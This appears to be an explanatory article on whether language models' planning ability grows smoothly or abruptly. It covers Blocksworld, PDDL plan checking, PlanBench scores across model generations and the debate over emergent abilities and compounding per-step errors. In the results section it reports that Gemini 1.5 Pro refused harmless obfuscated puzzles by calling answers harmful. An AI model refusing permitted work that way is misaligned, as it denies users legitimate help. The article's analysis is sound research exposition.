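# Does the planning ability of language models improve smoothly or abruptly?

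## Planning tests, and what "smooth" and "abrupt" can mean

Planning is deciding which actions to take, and in what order, to reach a goal. For most of the history of artificial intelligence, this was done by specialised search programs called planners. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, were not designed to plan. They are trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in huge amounts of text. Early models could not reliably rearrange three toy blocks. A few years later, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) found that the best models performed as well as the winners of a planning competition.

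Researchers disagree about whether that rise is smooth or abrupt. The answer matters for safety because planning is one of the abilities that would let an AI system pursue harmful aims effectively. If planning ability grows steadily, developers can track it, test safeguards on weaker systems and fix them before stronger systems arrive. If it jumps, developers may have little warning.

Google DeepMind's safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), includes "approximate continuity" among its core assumptions. This means that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly as computing power, research effort and data increase, with no large jumps relative to those inputs. If this holds, the company can test its methods as capabilities improve, and the methods don't have to work on arbitrarily capable systems. The assumption doesn't limit how fast capabilities rise over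 time, so they could still increase sharply within a year if the inputs did too.

### Classical planning

Most of the puzzle tests use classical planning, in which the planner knows the starting state, the available actions and what each action does, and chance plays no part. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) write in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that "only deliberation is required" in such problems. Carrying out the steps of a known plan, called execution, is a separate skill.

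*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a widely used set of planning tests for language models, defines a classical planning problem as a triple ⟨D, I, G⟩ of a domain, an initial state and a goal. A state is a set of facts, such as "C is on A". The domain lists the kinds of fact that can hold and the actions that can change them. Each action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*) (facts that must hold before it), add effects add(*a*) (facts it makes true) and delete effects del(*a*) (facts it makes false). The action is possible in state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it produces the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the final state contains every fact in G.

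These rules are simple, but they can generate very hard problems. Classical planning in general is PSPACE-complete, which roughly means that a solver may need an enormous amount of time but only a modest amount of memory. The o1 study by Valmeekam and colleagues contrasts planning with scheduling, the allocation of times and resources, which is NP-hard and which they treat as easier. By that standard, several benchmarks with "planning" in their names, including ones about trips and calendars, are scheduling tests.

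### One puzzle worked through

Blocksworld is a family of puzzles in which a hand uses four actions to move blocks one at a time and build given stacks. A block is "clear" when nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it.

| Action | Must hold beforehand | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is on the table; x is clear; hand is empty | hand holds x | x is on the table; x is clear; hand is empty |
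| Put down x | hand holds x | x is on the table; x is clear; hand is empty | hand holds x |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty | hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty |
| Stack x on y | hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty | hand holds x; y is clear |

Suppose that C stands on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions build it:

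1. Unstack C from A. The hand holds C, and A is clear.
2. Put down C. All three blocks are on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks have to change place and each move takes two actions.

The goal has two parts, "A on B" and "B on C", and the obvious approach is to finish one before starting the other. *Blocks World*, a set of teaching notes, traces a planner that begins with "A on B". It unstacks C, puts it down, picks up A and stacks it on B. Those four actions complete the first part, but the planner can't move B onto C while A is on top of B. It must take A off, put it on the table, move B onto C and put A back, which brings the total to ten actions.

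Starting with "B on C" leads to the same problem. The planner can put B on C in two actions, but C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a stack of three and can't be freed without taking B off. A planner that never undoes finished work therefore gets stuck whichever part it does first. The six-action plan avoids this by mixing the two parts. It clears A, which is needed for "A on B", then puts B on C, and then puts A on B.

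Planning researchers call this puzzle the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, whose thesis *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973) presented HACKER, a program that wrote procedures for solving problems and stored them for reuse. Modern planners solve the puzzle easily. It is still a good small example of why planning takes more than making one sensible move after another, since every action in the ten-step detour is legal and most look like progress.

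The detour is also a valid plan. Most tests of language models accept any valid plan (researchers call this satisficing planning), and only some require the shortest one. In one sample answer printed in *PlanBench*, GPT-4 takes six actions to solve a problem that needs four, because it moves a block it could have left alone, but the answer still counts as a success.

### Writing problems down and checking the answers

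Researchers write these problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 so that competing planners could all run on the same problems. A domain file describes the possible facts and actions, and a task file gives the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. Here are the "stack" action and the start and goal of the puzzle above:

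```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))

(:init (on c a) (ontable a) (ontable b)
       (clear c) (clear b) (handempty))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

A language model receives such files as plain text or in an English version. The Blocksworld prompt in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) is typical. It contains the full four-action domain, one solved example, the new problem, and an instruction to return only the plan.

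PDDL fixes what every action does, so a program can check any proposed plan without human judgement. The standard checker is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox (2004) first built to check several thousand plans from the third International Planning Competition. VAL starts from the initial state and goes through the actions in order. For each action, it tests the preconditions against the current state, then removes the facts in the delete effects and adds those in the add effects. At the end it compares the final state with the goal. In the puzzle above, a plan that began with "pick up A" would fail at once, because C is on top of A. A plan that stopped after the fourth action would pass every precondition test but fail the goal check, because A would be on the table.

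VAL can also report where a plan went wrong and suggest repairs, but benchmark scores usually leave that information out. The common measure is coverage, the number of problems for which the model finds a valid plan. A plan with one bad action out of two hundred therefore adds nothing to coverage, the same as a nonsensical answer. In *PlanBench*, an answer also counts as wrong if the software cannot extract a plan from it, so a model can lose points for untidy formatting.

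A model might also do well on Blocksworld by remembering it. The puzzle is decades old, and words like "stack" and "table" let a model draw on common sense. Researchers therefore replace the meaningful names with unrelated words or random strings. The best-known of these obfuscated versions is "Mystery Blocksworld". The underlying puzzle stays the same, so a classical planner solves both versions in the same way, but a model that relies on familiar words should do worse on the obfuscated one.

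Some of the loss on obfuscated puzzles comes from trouble keeping track of meaningless symbols. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the relations in Blocksworld a few at a time, without changing the shortest plans. A language model's rate of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with complete renaming. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more garbled actions and more actions whose preconditions did not hold. Whether to call this a weakness in planning is partly a matter of judgment.

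Obfuscation does not rule out memory either. Corrêa and colleagues read the reasoning that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote while working on obfuscated problems and found that it often recognised the original puzzle from its structure alone. This happened in four of their eight puzzle families, including Blocksworld. In the other four, the model never recognised the puzzle but still solved nearly as many problems as it had with the plain names, so recognition cannot be the main explanation for its results.

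### Ordinary models and reasoning models

An ordinary language model writes its answer token by token, so the time it takes depends on the length of the answer, regardless of how hard the question is. A reasoning model is trained further with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This training teaches it to write a long chain of thought before it answers, and to write more when the problem is harder. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known example. OpenAI did not publish the details, but Valmeekam and colleagues guessed in their o1 study that it added a phase of reinforcement learning and some procedure for using more computation on harder questions.

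The Sussman anomaly shows why this might help. Suppose an ordinary model, asked for the plan alone, begins "unstack C, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B". Those actions are now part of its answer, so the shortest plan it can still give is the ten-step detour. A reasoning model can write the same four actions in its chain of thought, detect that A now blocks B from being moved, and start again before it answers.

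The two kinds overlap somewhat, since a prompt can ask an ordinary model to write out intermediate steps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reported that this beat plain prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or more.

### Abrupt against what?

That last finding is an example of what Wei and colleagues call an emergent ability, one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They plot performance against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. In a typical case, three-digit addition and subtraction, the GPT-3 models' scores stayed near zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations.

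The scale axis can show either training compute or number of parameters. Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as Gopher but took similar compute to train, so the two models are close together on a graph of compute and far apart on a graph of parameters. Wei and colleagues also warn that the threshold for an ability is not fixed, since better training data may lower it.

Plotting against training steps means following one model as it learns. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, did this with small language models, ten training runs for each size, on simple text tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then leapt between two saved checkpoints. The leap came at different points in different runs, and earlier on average in larger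 models. Average the runs together and the leaps blur into a slope that no single model ever climbed. (None of these tasks was planning.)

Release date is the most important axis for warning time and the hardest to interpret, because a company may change the compute, data and training method between releases, and also chooses when to publish. A steep rise in planning ability over time is compatible with DeepMind's approximate continuity if the inputs also rose steeply.

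Plotting performance against puzzle length gives a different kind of graph, because the model stays the same while the problems get longer. The curve therefore falls, and a sudden drop marks the limit of one model. By itself, the drop doesn't show how fast that limit moves from one model to the next. Debnath and colleagues define length as the number of actions in the shortest plan. Counting objects is easier but cruder. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.76 in their Blocksworld problems and only 0.54 in Logistics, a family of puzzles about delivering packages.

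Researchers choose what to plot on the vertical axis, just as they choose the horizontal one. Whole-plan success gives credit only for a complete valid plan, while per-step accuracy, the probability that a model gets one step right, gives credit for partial progress. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that the choice of measure can make the same improvement look abrupt or smooth. They scored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems in two ways. When every digit had to be right, performance on longer problems jumped suddenly with model size. When they counted how many tokens were wrong, performance improved steadily.

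All-or-nothing scoring does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots scores on two sets of exam questions against pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Performance improved sharply once the loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous measures such as the Brier score, a squared-error measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make other jumps disappear. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the tests differ and the scores are plotted against different quantities.

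A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail score but climbs steadily under a finer one. For planning, the answer should depend on what the score is used for. A plan to build a tower fails if only five of its six moves are right, so whole plans matter most when the concern is consequences. The finer score is better for forecasting because it can rise while the pass-or-fail score is still zero, though it gives warning only if someone is measuring it.

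Per-step accuracy is also harder to define in planning than in arithmetic, where a digit is either right or wrong. In the ten-step detour, "pick up A" is the mistake, even though it is legal and eventually leads to the goal. A researcher has to decide whether a "correct" step is one that the rules allow, one from which the goal is still reachable, or one that lies on a shortest plan. In Blocksworld the hand can reverse any move, so a bad step only makes the plan longer. But in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, one push into a corner can make the problem unsolvable.

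The remaining measure is task length, which is how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Researchers measure it either in steps (the horizon length) or in the time skilled humans need for the same task (the time horizon). If the horizon length doubled with every generation of models, it would form a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But on a test made up entirely of thirty-step puzzles, the same models would fail almost all of the puzzles for several generations, then improve to solving most of them over the next few.

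### Jumps between two models

Many claims of sudden progress compare one named model with the next, which can make the cause of a jump hard to identify. Corrêa and colleagues describe a "dramatic leap" within OpenAI's GPT family, from 20 solved problems out of 360 for GPT-4.1 to 205 for GPT-5. They think the likely cause is GPT-5's training for reasoning, and they may well be right. But GPT-5 also writes a long chain of thought before answering, which GPT-4.1 does not, so the comparison mixes a change in training with a large increase in computation per answer. Reasoning can use a lot of computation. On some obfuscated problems, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro used its entire allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

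The data also have a gap. OpenAI released o1 seven months before GPT-4.1, but Corrêa and colleagues tested neither o1 nor any other OpenAI reasoning model released before GPT-5. Their GPT series therefore consists of two ordinary models followed by a reasoning model, and scores rise most steeply where the untested models would fall. Schaeffer and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-3. Only four sizes were publicly available, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so a gradual improvement between them could have gone unseen. Small test sets also make gradual improvement look more abrupt, because a model that solves one problem in a thousand will most likely score zero on a test of a hundred.

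Better comparisons change one thing at a time. Researchers can run the same model with a low and a high limit on reasoning tokens, or test it before and after reinforcement learning. If a company has released intermediate models, testing them is the easiest check.

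## Calculation: how steady gains per step become sudden gains on whole plans

Suppose a language model gets each step of a plan right with probability *p*, regardless of what happened earlier, and never repairs a mistake. It then completes a plan of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 90% accuracy per step, it completes a 16-step plan in about 19% of attempts. At 95% accuracy, it succeeds in about 44% of attempts, and at 99%, about 85%.

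The formula also works backwards. Setting *p*ⁿ equal to a chosen success rate *s* and solving for *n* gives the horizon length:

H = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For a success rate of 50%, the horizon is about 7 steps at *p* = 0.9, 69 steps at 0.99 and 693 steps at 0.999. When *p* is close to 1, ln(*p*) is roughly −(1 − *p*), so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon.

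The table below follows a series of imaginary models, each with half the error rate of the one before.

| Per-step accuracy | 50% horizon (steps) | Success on 16-step plans | Success on 100-step plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 3% | below 0.001% |
| 90% | 7 | 19% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 14 | 44% | 0.6% |
| 97.5% | 27 | 67% | 8% |
| 98.75% | 55 | 82% | 28% |
| 99.38% | 111 | 90% | 53% |
| 99.69% | 221 | 95% | 73% |

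These models improve gradually, although the column for 100-step plans appears to show a jump. To a researcher who measured only per-step accuracy, progress would seem to have stalled, because the last few models differ by about a percentage point or less.

There is a limit to how sharp this effect can be. Success depends on the error rate per step multiplied by the number of steps, so it rises along the same curve for every plan length, but longer plans need a lower error rate to reach the same point. Going from 10% to 90% success requires halving the error rate about four and a half times. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 solved 20 of 360 problems and GPT-5 solved 205. If all the problems were equally long, the error rate per step would have to fall about fivefold to produce that gain, and with problems of mixed length it would have to fall further. So even with the arithmetic magnifying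 it, the improvement per step must have been large.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the formula. In a 2023 debate, the computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions and argued that long tasks are hopeless because errors compound. One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue that small gains in accuracy also compound, so the horizon can keep doubling while scores on short tests flatten out.

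### Execution with the plan supplied

Both readings assume that *p* stays constant and that models don't repair their mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested how *p* changes over a long task when the model only has to execute a plan. Their prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn the researchers name a word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total. The sequence of words is the plan and the dictionary is the knowledge, so the model doesn't have to decide what to do or recall anything from training.

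The first experiment tested seven open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although their first-turn scores hardly differed.

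A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would give a horizon of 15 turns. Qwen3-32B started out nearly perfect, so its accuracy must have fallen in later turns, and Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell in all the models. They count a turn as right if the model correctly updates its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline isn't an automatic result of early mistakes.

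Models could do the individual operations, looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers, almost perfectly over long runs. But their accuracy gradually declined when they had to keep a running total, and declined further when they also had to look up each number.

The decline may happen because the conversation gets longer, because it fills up with the model's own mistakes, or both. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. Even when every past answer was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length does some harm. With more planted errors, accuracy fell further. The researchers call this second effect "self-conditioning" and suggest that it comes from training on text prediction, because the most likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error. Models with more than 200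 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost unaffected by length but still made more mistakes after seeing mistakes.

Reasoning removed the effect. With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models had the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every previous answer in the history was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than plausible text. It may also be because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn independently. Telling a model to check its previous total worked less well. The Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of context, while the Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

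The researchers also gave models many words in a single turn and searched for the longest list that each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not manage four steps, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 10,000 steps, compared with one in 450 for a model that reaches 100 steps.

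The gap between V3 and R1 is a jump in horizon length itself, so all-or-nothing scoring of long tasks can't account for it. Much of the jump comes from being able to write down intermediate totals. Ordinary models also managed far more steps when a prompt asked them to reason in writing, though models trained to reason with reinforcement learning did better still. A Gemma model improved only slightly when the researchers took the most common of many direct answers, even though these used as many tokens as written reasoning would have needed.

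Real tasks, unlike a running sum, may have several correct plans, which makes it harder to identify the mistaken step. Sinha and colleagues judged that between 20% and 48% of failed runs from three agent benchmarks resembled self-conditioning, but they based this on reading the runs. They showed more clearly that a model can fail a long task without any failure of planning. They think this explains some of the reported "collapse" of reasoning models on long puzzles.

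### Is the error rate constant?

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested the formula more directly, on nine older models and four tasks of up to 32 steps. Three tasks loosely resembled the running sum. In the fourth, the model had to follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each one. The curve from *p*ⁿ fitted best of three candidates in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then fell sharply.

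On the chain task, Qwen2.5-72B's success rate fell more sharply than the formula predicts. It succeeded every time with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% of the time with sixteen. Under the formula, doubling the length squares the success rate, so the rate at sixteen links should have been about 76%. The rates are all multiples of a fifteenth, which suggests only fifteen attempts at each length, but that is enough to distinguish 13% from 76%. Across long runs, models' average accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and they rarely recovered after a mistake. This agrees with the decline that Sinha and colleagues found. Mittal's projections to longer benchmarks are less useful because they don't follow from the formula. At the stated accuracy of 61% per step, a model would complete eight steps about 2% of the time, not the projected 42%.

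For more realistic work, most of the evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate per minute of human work roughly fits METR's results. But if the rate were constant, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that it was between a sixth and a quarter. Success falls more slowly with length than a constant rate predicts, and Ord has since concluded that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on.

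That conclusion may be premature, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model has 99% accuracy per step on half of its tasks and 80% on the other half. It completes about 51% of ten-step tasks and 41% of twenty-step tasks. If every step had the same accuracy, 51% at ten steps would imply only 26% at twenty. The error rate stays constant within each task, but almost all of the twenty-step successes come from the easy half.

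*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the usual curve of success against task length cannot separate these explanations, and proposes running each task twice. If the failure rate is constant within a task, succeeding on both runs is exactly as likely as succeeding once on a task twice as long. In the first version of METR's data, succeeding on both runs was more likely for all five frontier models. This suggests that the failure rate rises during a task rather than staying constant or falling, unless the human time for a task is a poor guide to its difficulty. In a later version of the data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. It is still unknown whether *p* stays constant in real agent work.

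### Adding repair

Now let the model catch and fix a share *r* of its mistakes before they do any harm. A step ruins the plan only if the model gets it wrong and also misses the error, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). The chance of completing the plan becomes

[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% horizon of 69 steps. If it also fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, its horizon rises to 693 steps, the same as if its accuracy had risen to 99.9%. The gains from making fewer mistakes and from fixing them multiply, so if a new model makes half as many mistakes as the last one and also begins to fix half of those, its horizon grows fourfold.

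Repair can also change the shape of the curve in puzzles such as Blocksworld, where every move is reversible. Suppose, as a simplification, that each right step brings the model one step closer to the goal and each wrong step takes it one step further away. If its accuracy per step is *p*, it gains 2*p* − 1 steps per action on average. At 90% accuracy, a 100-step plan takes about 125 actions, and the model almost always reaches the goal if the number of actions isn't limited. Without repair, it would succeed about three times in 100,000.

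This version has a real threshold at 50% accuracy. At 48%, the model drifts away from the goal and completes a 100-step plan in about 0.03% of attempts, however long it keeps going. At 52%, it always reaches the goal eventually, though it needs about 2,500 actions. A small, smooth increase in accuracy across the threshold therefore turns near-certain failure into success, a much sharper change than *p*ⁿ can produce. This requires a puzzle without dead ends and a model that can still track its position after a mistake. Self-conditioning makes recovery harder, since each mistake makes the next one more likely.

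There is less evidence on repair than on accuracy. The older models Mittal tested seldom recovered from their mistakes. METR's staff read failed runs from an early GPT-4 model and a later model, and thought the later one was markedly better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating actions that had already failed.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same formula is central to a dispute that began with the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. They saw that scoring might partly explain sudden emergence, because gradual improvement could look sudden if a long answer counts only when every part is right. They also found that on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests, small models gave the right answers steadily more probability while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because many of the jumps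 were on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers.

A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues developed the idea into a full argument. They assumed that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows, so that *p*, now the probability of getting one token right, rises smoothly. The probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is then about *p*ᴸ, which for long answers stays near zero before rising sharply. This formula treats tokens as independent, which they acknowledged is not really true, but the curves looked like the published jumps.

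Besides rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic answers, Schaeffer and colleagues generated many more test problems and found that the small models, which had seemed to score zero, were getting a few right. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade. They responded to the objection from Wei and colleagues by pointing out that a multiple-choice grade switches from wrong to right when the correct option becomes the most probable, even if its probability has been rising slowly. When Schaeffer's team rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared.

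"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also produced this effect in simple networks that compress and reconstruct images. The networks' errors shrink smoothly with size, but when an image counted as reconstructed only if its error fell below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

Schaeffer told his university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. The paper is more cautious, claiming only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages and explicitly leaving open that language models can have real ones.

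Critics answered that a smoother measure is not always better. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A measure that scores each digit would give the answer 2724 most of the credit, even though it is off by 7,000. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English, where performance jumped even under measures that give partial credit.

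The best-known counter-evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, in which Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models of different sizes. On four of twelve test sets (two of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), every model scored at chance until its pre-training loss fell to about 2.2, whatever its size. This threshold remained when they used continuous measures.

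This is good evidence that metrics don't create every threshold, but it is not evidence of a sudden jump, because performance stays flat until the loss falls below 2.2 and then climbs gradually. The Brier score also began to improve before the threshold, although Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement did not always reflect progress on the task. They used continuous measures only for the exams, so the choice of metric could still explain the threshold on the word problems, which are closer to planning because they take several steps.

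### What later studies added

Most scaling graphs show one trained model at each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Rosie Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size, identical except for their random starting point. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes they fell into two groups, one that could do it and one that mostly could not. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model per size would see a jump wherever one model happened to fall in the weaker group and the next size up in the stronger one.

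The two groups remained under a continuous measure of error, so the scoring did not create the gap between them. The smallest models never succeeded, and successful ones appeared abruptly once the models had three layers. But most models succeeded only at a much larger size, so a graph showing one model at each size would have put the threshold in the wrong place.

Baherwani and colleagues found similar randomness during training and identified a cause. Each leap came when the model learned a particular attention pattern, that is, which earlier tokens to use when predicting the next one. When they copied the new patterns into a version of the model saved just before the leap, that version immediately gained most of the ability. The abrupt change here is inside the network, so using a different metric would not remove it.

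According to the survey, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on a mixture of web text and invented biographies learned almost nothing from the biographies until these made up a large enough share of the data. The transition was sharp even in loss, which is a continuous measure. Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found uneven curves but no sharp transitions. The two findings are compatible because averaging over thousands of models with different designs and training data would blur any jumps in individual models. None of these studies tested planning.

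*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) argues that emergence comes from the complex interactions inside a network, and that the debate over metrics misses this. That may be the right way to use the word "emergence", but it doesn't help predict when a model will start completing 100-step plans. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that performance on particular tasks remains difficult to extrapolate even with carefully chosen metrics.

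### What the metric argument settles

A sudden rise in the number of complete plans a model gets right is not enough to show that the model itself changed suddenly, because steady gains in accuracy per step, *p*, can produce a sudden rise in *p*ⁿ. But this metric argument doesn't show that accuracy per step always improves steadily. It can rise sharply when developers change the method, as the difference between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 suggests, and that kind of jump isn't caused by the scoring.

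A jump in whole-plan success is just as important when the underlying curve is smooth. A model with 95% accuracy per step completes about one in 170 plans of 100 steps. After its error rate halves three times, it completes more than half. Anyone who had been relying on the model's failures to keep it from doing something that takes 100 steps would lose that protection in the same few model generations.

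Tracking the error rate per step would give earlier warning than whole-plan scores, but it is harder than the formula suggests. Measuring an error rate of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of scored steps. Short tests will also make long plans look too easy if one mistake makes others more likely, and too hard if the model is good at correcting its mistakes.

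## Test scores across model generations

The longest record of how well language models plan comes from PlanBench. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University developed it in 2022 and kept testing new models on the same 600 Blocksworld problems. Each problem has three to five blocks and takes 2 to 16 steps to solve. In September 2024, a week after OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared these two large reasoning models (LRMs) with ten ordinary language models. The scores below come from prompts without a worked example.

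| Model | Release | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 35% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 40% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | December 2023 | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 24% | refused to answer |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 59% | 0% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | April 2024 | 34% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 36% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 55% | 0% |
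| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 9% | 0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 56.6% | 19.1% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 97.8% | 52.8% |

### Ordinary models up to 2024

OpenAI's ordinary models barely improved on the plain problems between March 2023 and May 2024. Other companies' models improved more, though not steadily. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out three months after Claude 3 Opus and solved 27 fewer problems. Meta's models showed the clearest gain. LLaMA 3.1 405B, which has almost six times as many parameters as LLaMA 3 70B, solved 376 problems, compared with 205 for the smaller model.

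Small differences in this table mean little, because scores depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Adding one worked example lowered LLaMA 3.1 405B's score from 62.6% to 47.3% and raised Gemini 1 Pro's from 0.5% to 11.3%. Most gaps between one ordinary model and the next are no larger than these changes.

Scores on Mystery Blocksworld did not improve across model generations. In the standard test, the highest score with either prompt was 4.3%, from GPT-4, the oldest model in the table. Gemini 1.5 Pro's output consisted of refusals that described an answer as harmful. When GPT-4 was also given the key for translating the obfuscated words back into ordinary Blocksworld, it scored 10%. It should have scored about 35% if the strange vocabulary had been the only obstacle.

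### The first reasoning models

o1-preview solved 587 of the 600 plain problems and 317 of the Mystery ones. In case OpenAI had trained it on the published Mystery puzzles, Valmeekam and colleagues made a new version with random strings for names. o1-preview still solved 37.3%, where earlier models had scored zero. The researchers, who had spent two years arguing that language models can't plan, called the change a "quantum improvement".

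o1-mini's results are more useful for judging how sudden the change was. On plain Blocksworld it did slightly worse than LLaMA 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Opus, so someone who looked only at that column wouldn't have picked it out as a new kind of model. On Mystery Blocksworld it solved 115 problems, when the best ordinary model had solved 5 with the same kind of prompt.

The fairest comparison would be between each reasoning model and the ordinary model OpenAI built it from. OpenAI hasn't said which models those are, but Valmeekam and colleagues think o1 is most likely a modified GPT-4o. If they are right, and if o1-mini was likewise built from GPT-4o mini, the new method raised scores on plain problems from 36% to 98% for the larger model and from 9% to 57% for the smaller one. Both gains are far larger than any previous gain from a new ordinary model.

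One difference in scoring favoured o1-preview. The earlier models had to write their plans in the required format, but o1-preview often ignored formatting instructions, so the researchers used GPT-4o mini to translate its answers into PDDL before checking them. Some plans may have passed only because of this step. It can't explain much of the gap on Mystery Blocksworld, where the earlier models scored at or near zero.

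o1-preview was much weaker outside the original test set. On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, it solved 23.6%, and most of those needed fewer than 28 steps. Its use of reasoning tokens also levelled off on harder problems, which made the researchers suspect that OpenAI had capped them. With a larger allowance the same model might have done better.

Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether o1-preview could identify problems that have no solution. They took 100 of the original problems and added a fact to each goal that contradicted the rest. o1-preview correctly labelled 27% of them impossible. It returned an empty plan without explanation for another 19%, and a full plan that could not work for the remaining 54%. With random strings for names, it identified only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly labelled 11.5% of the solvable ones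 impossible. Earlier models had almost never labelled any problem impossible.

### How much of the gain was extra computation

o1-preview cost $42.12 per hundred problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4 and $0.65 for GPT-4o. For the price of one answer from o1-preview, a user could have bought about 23 from GPT-4.

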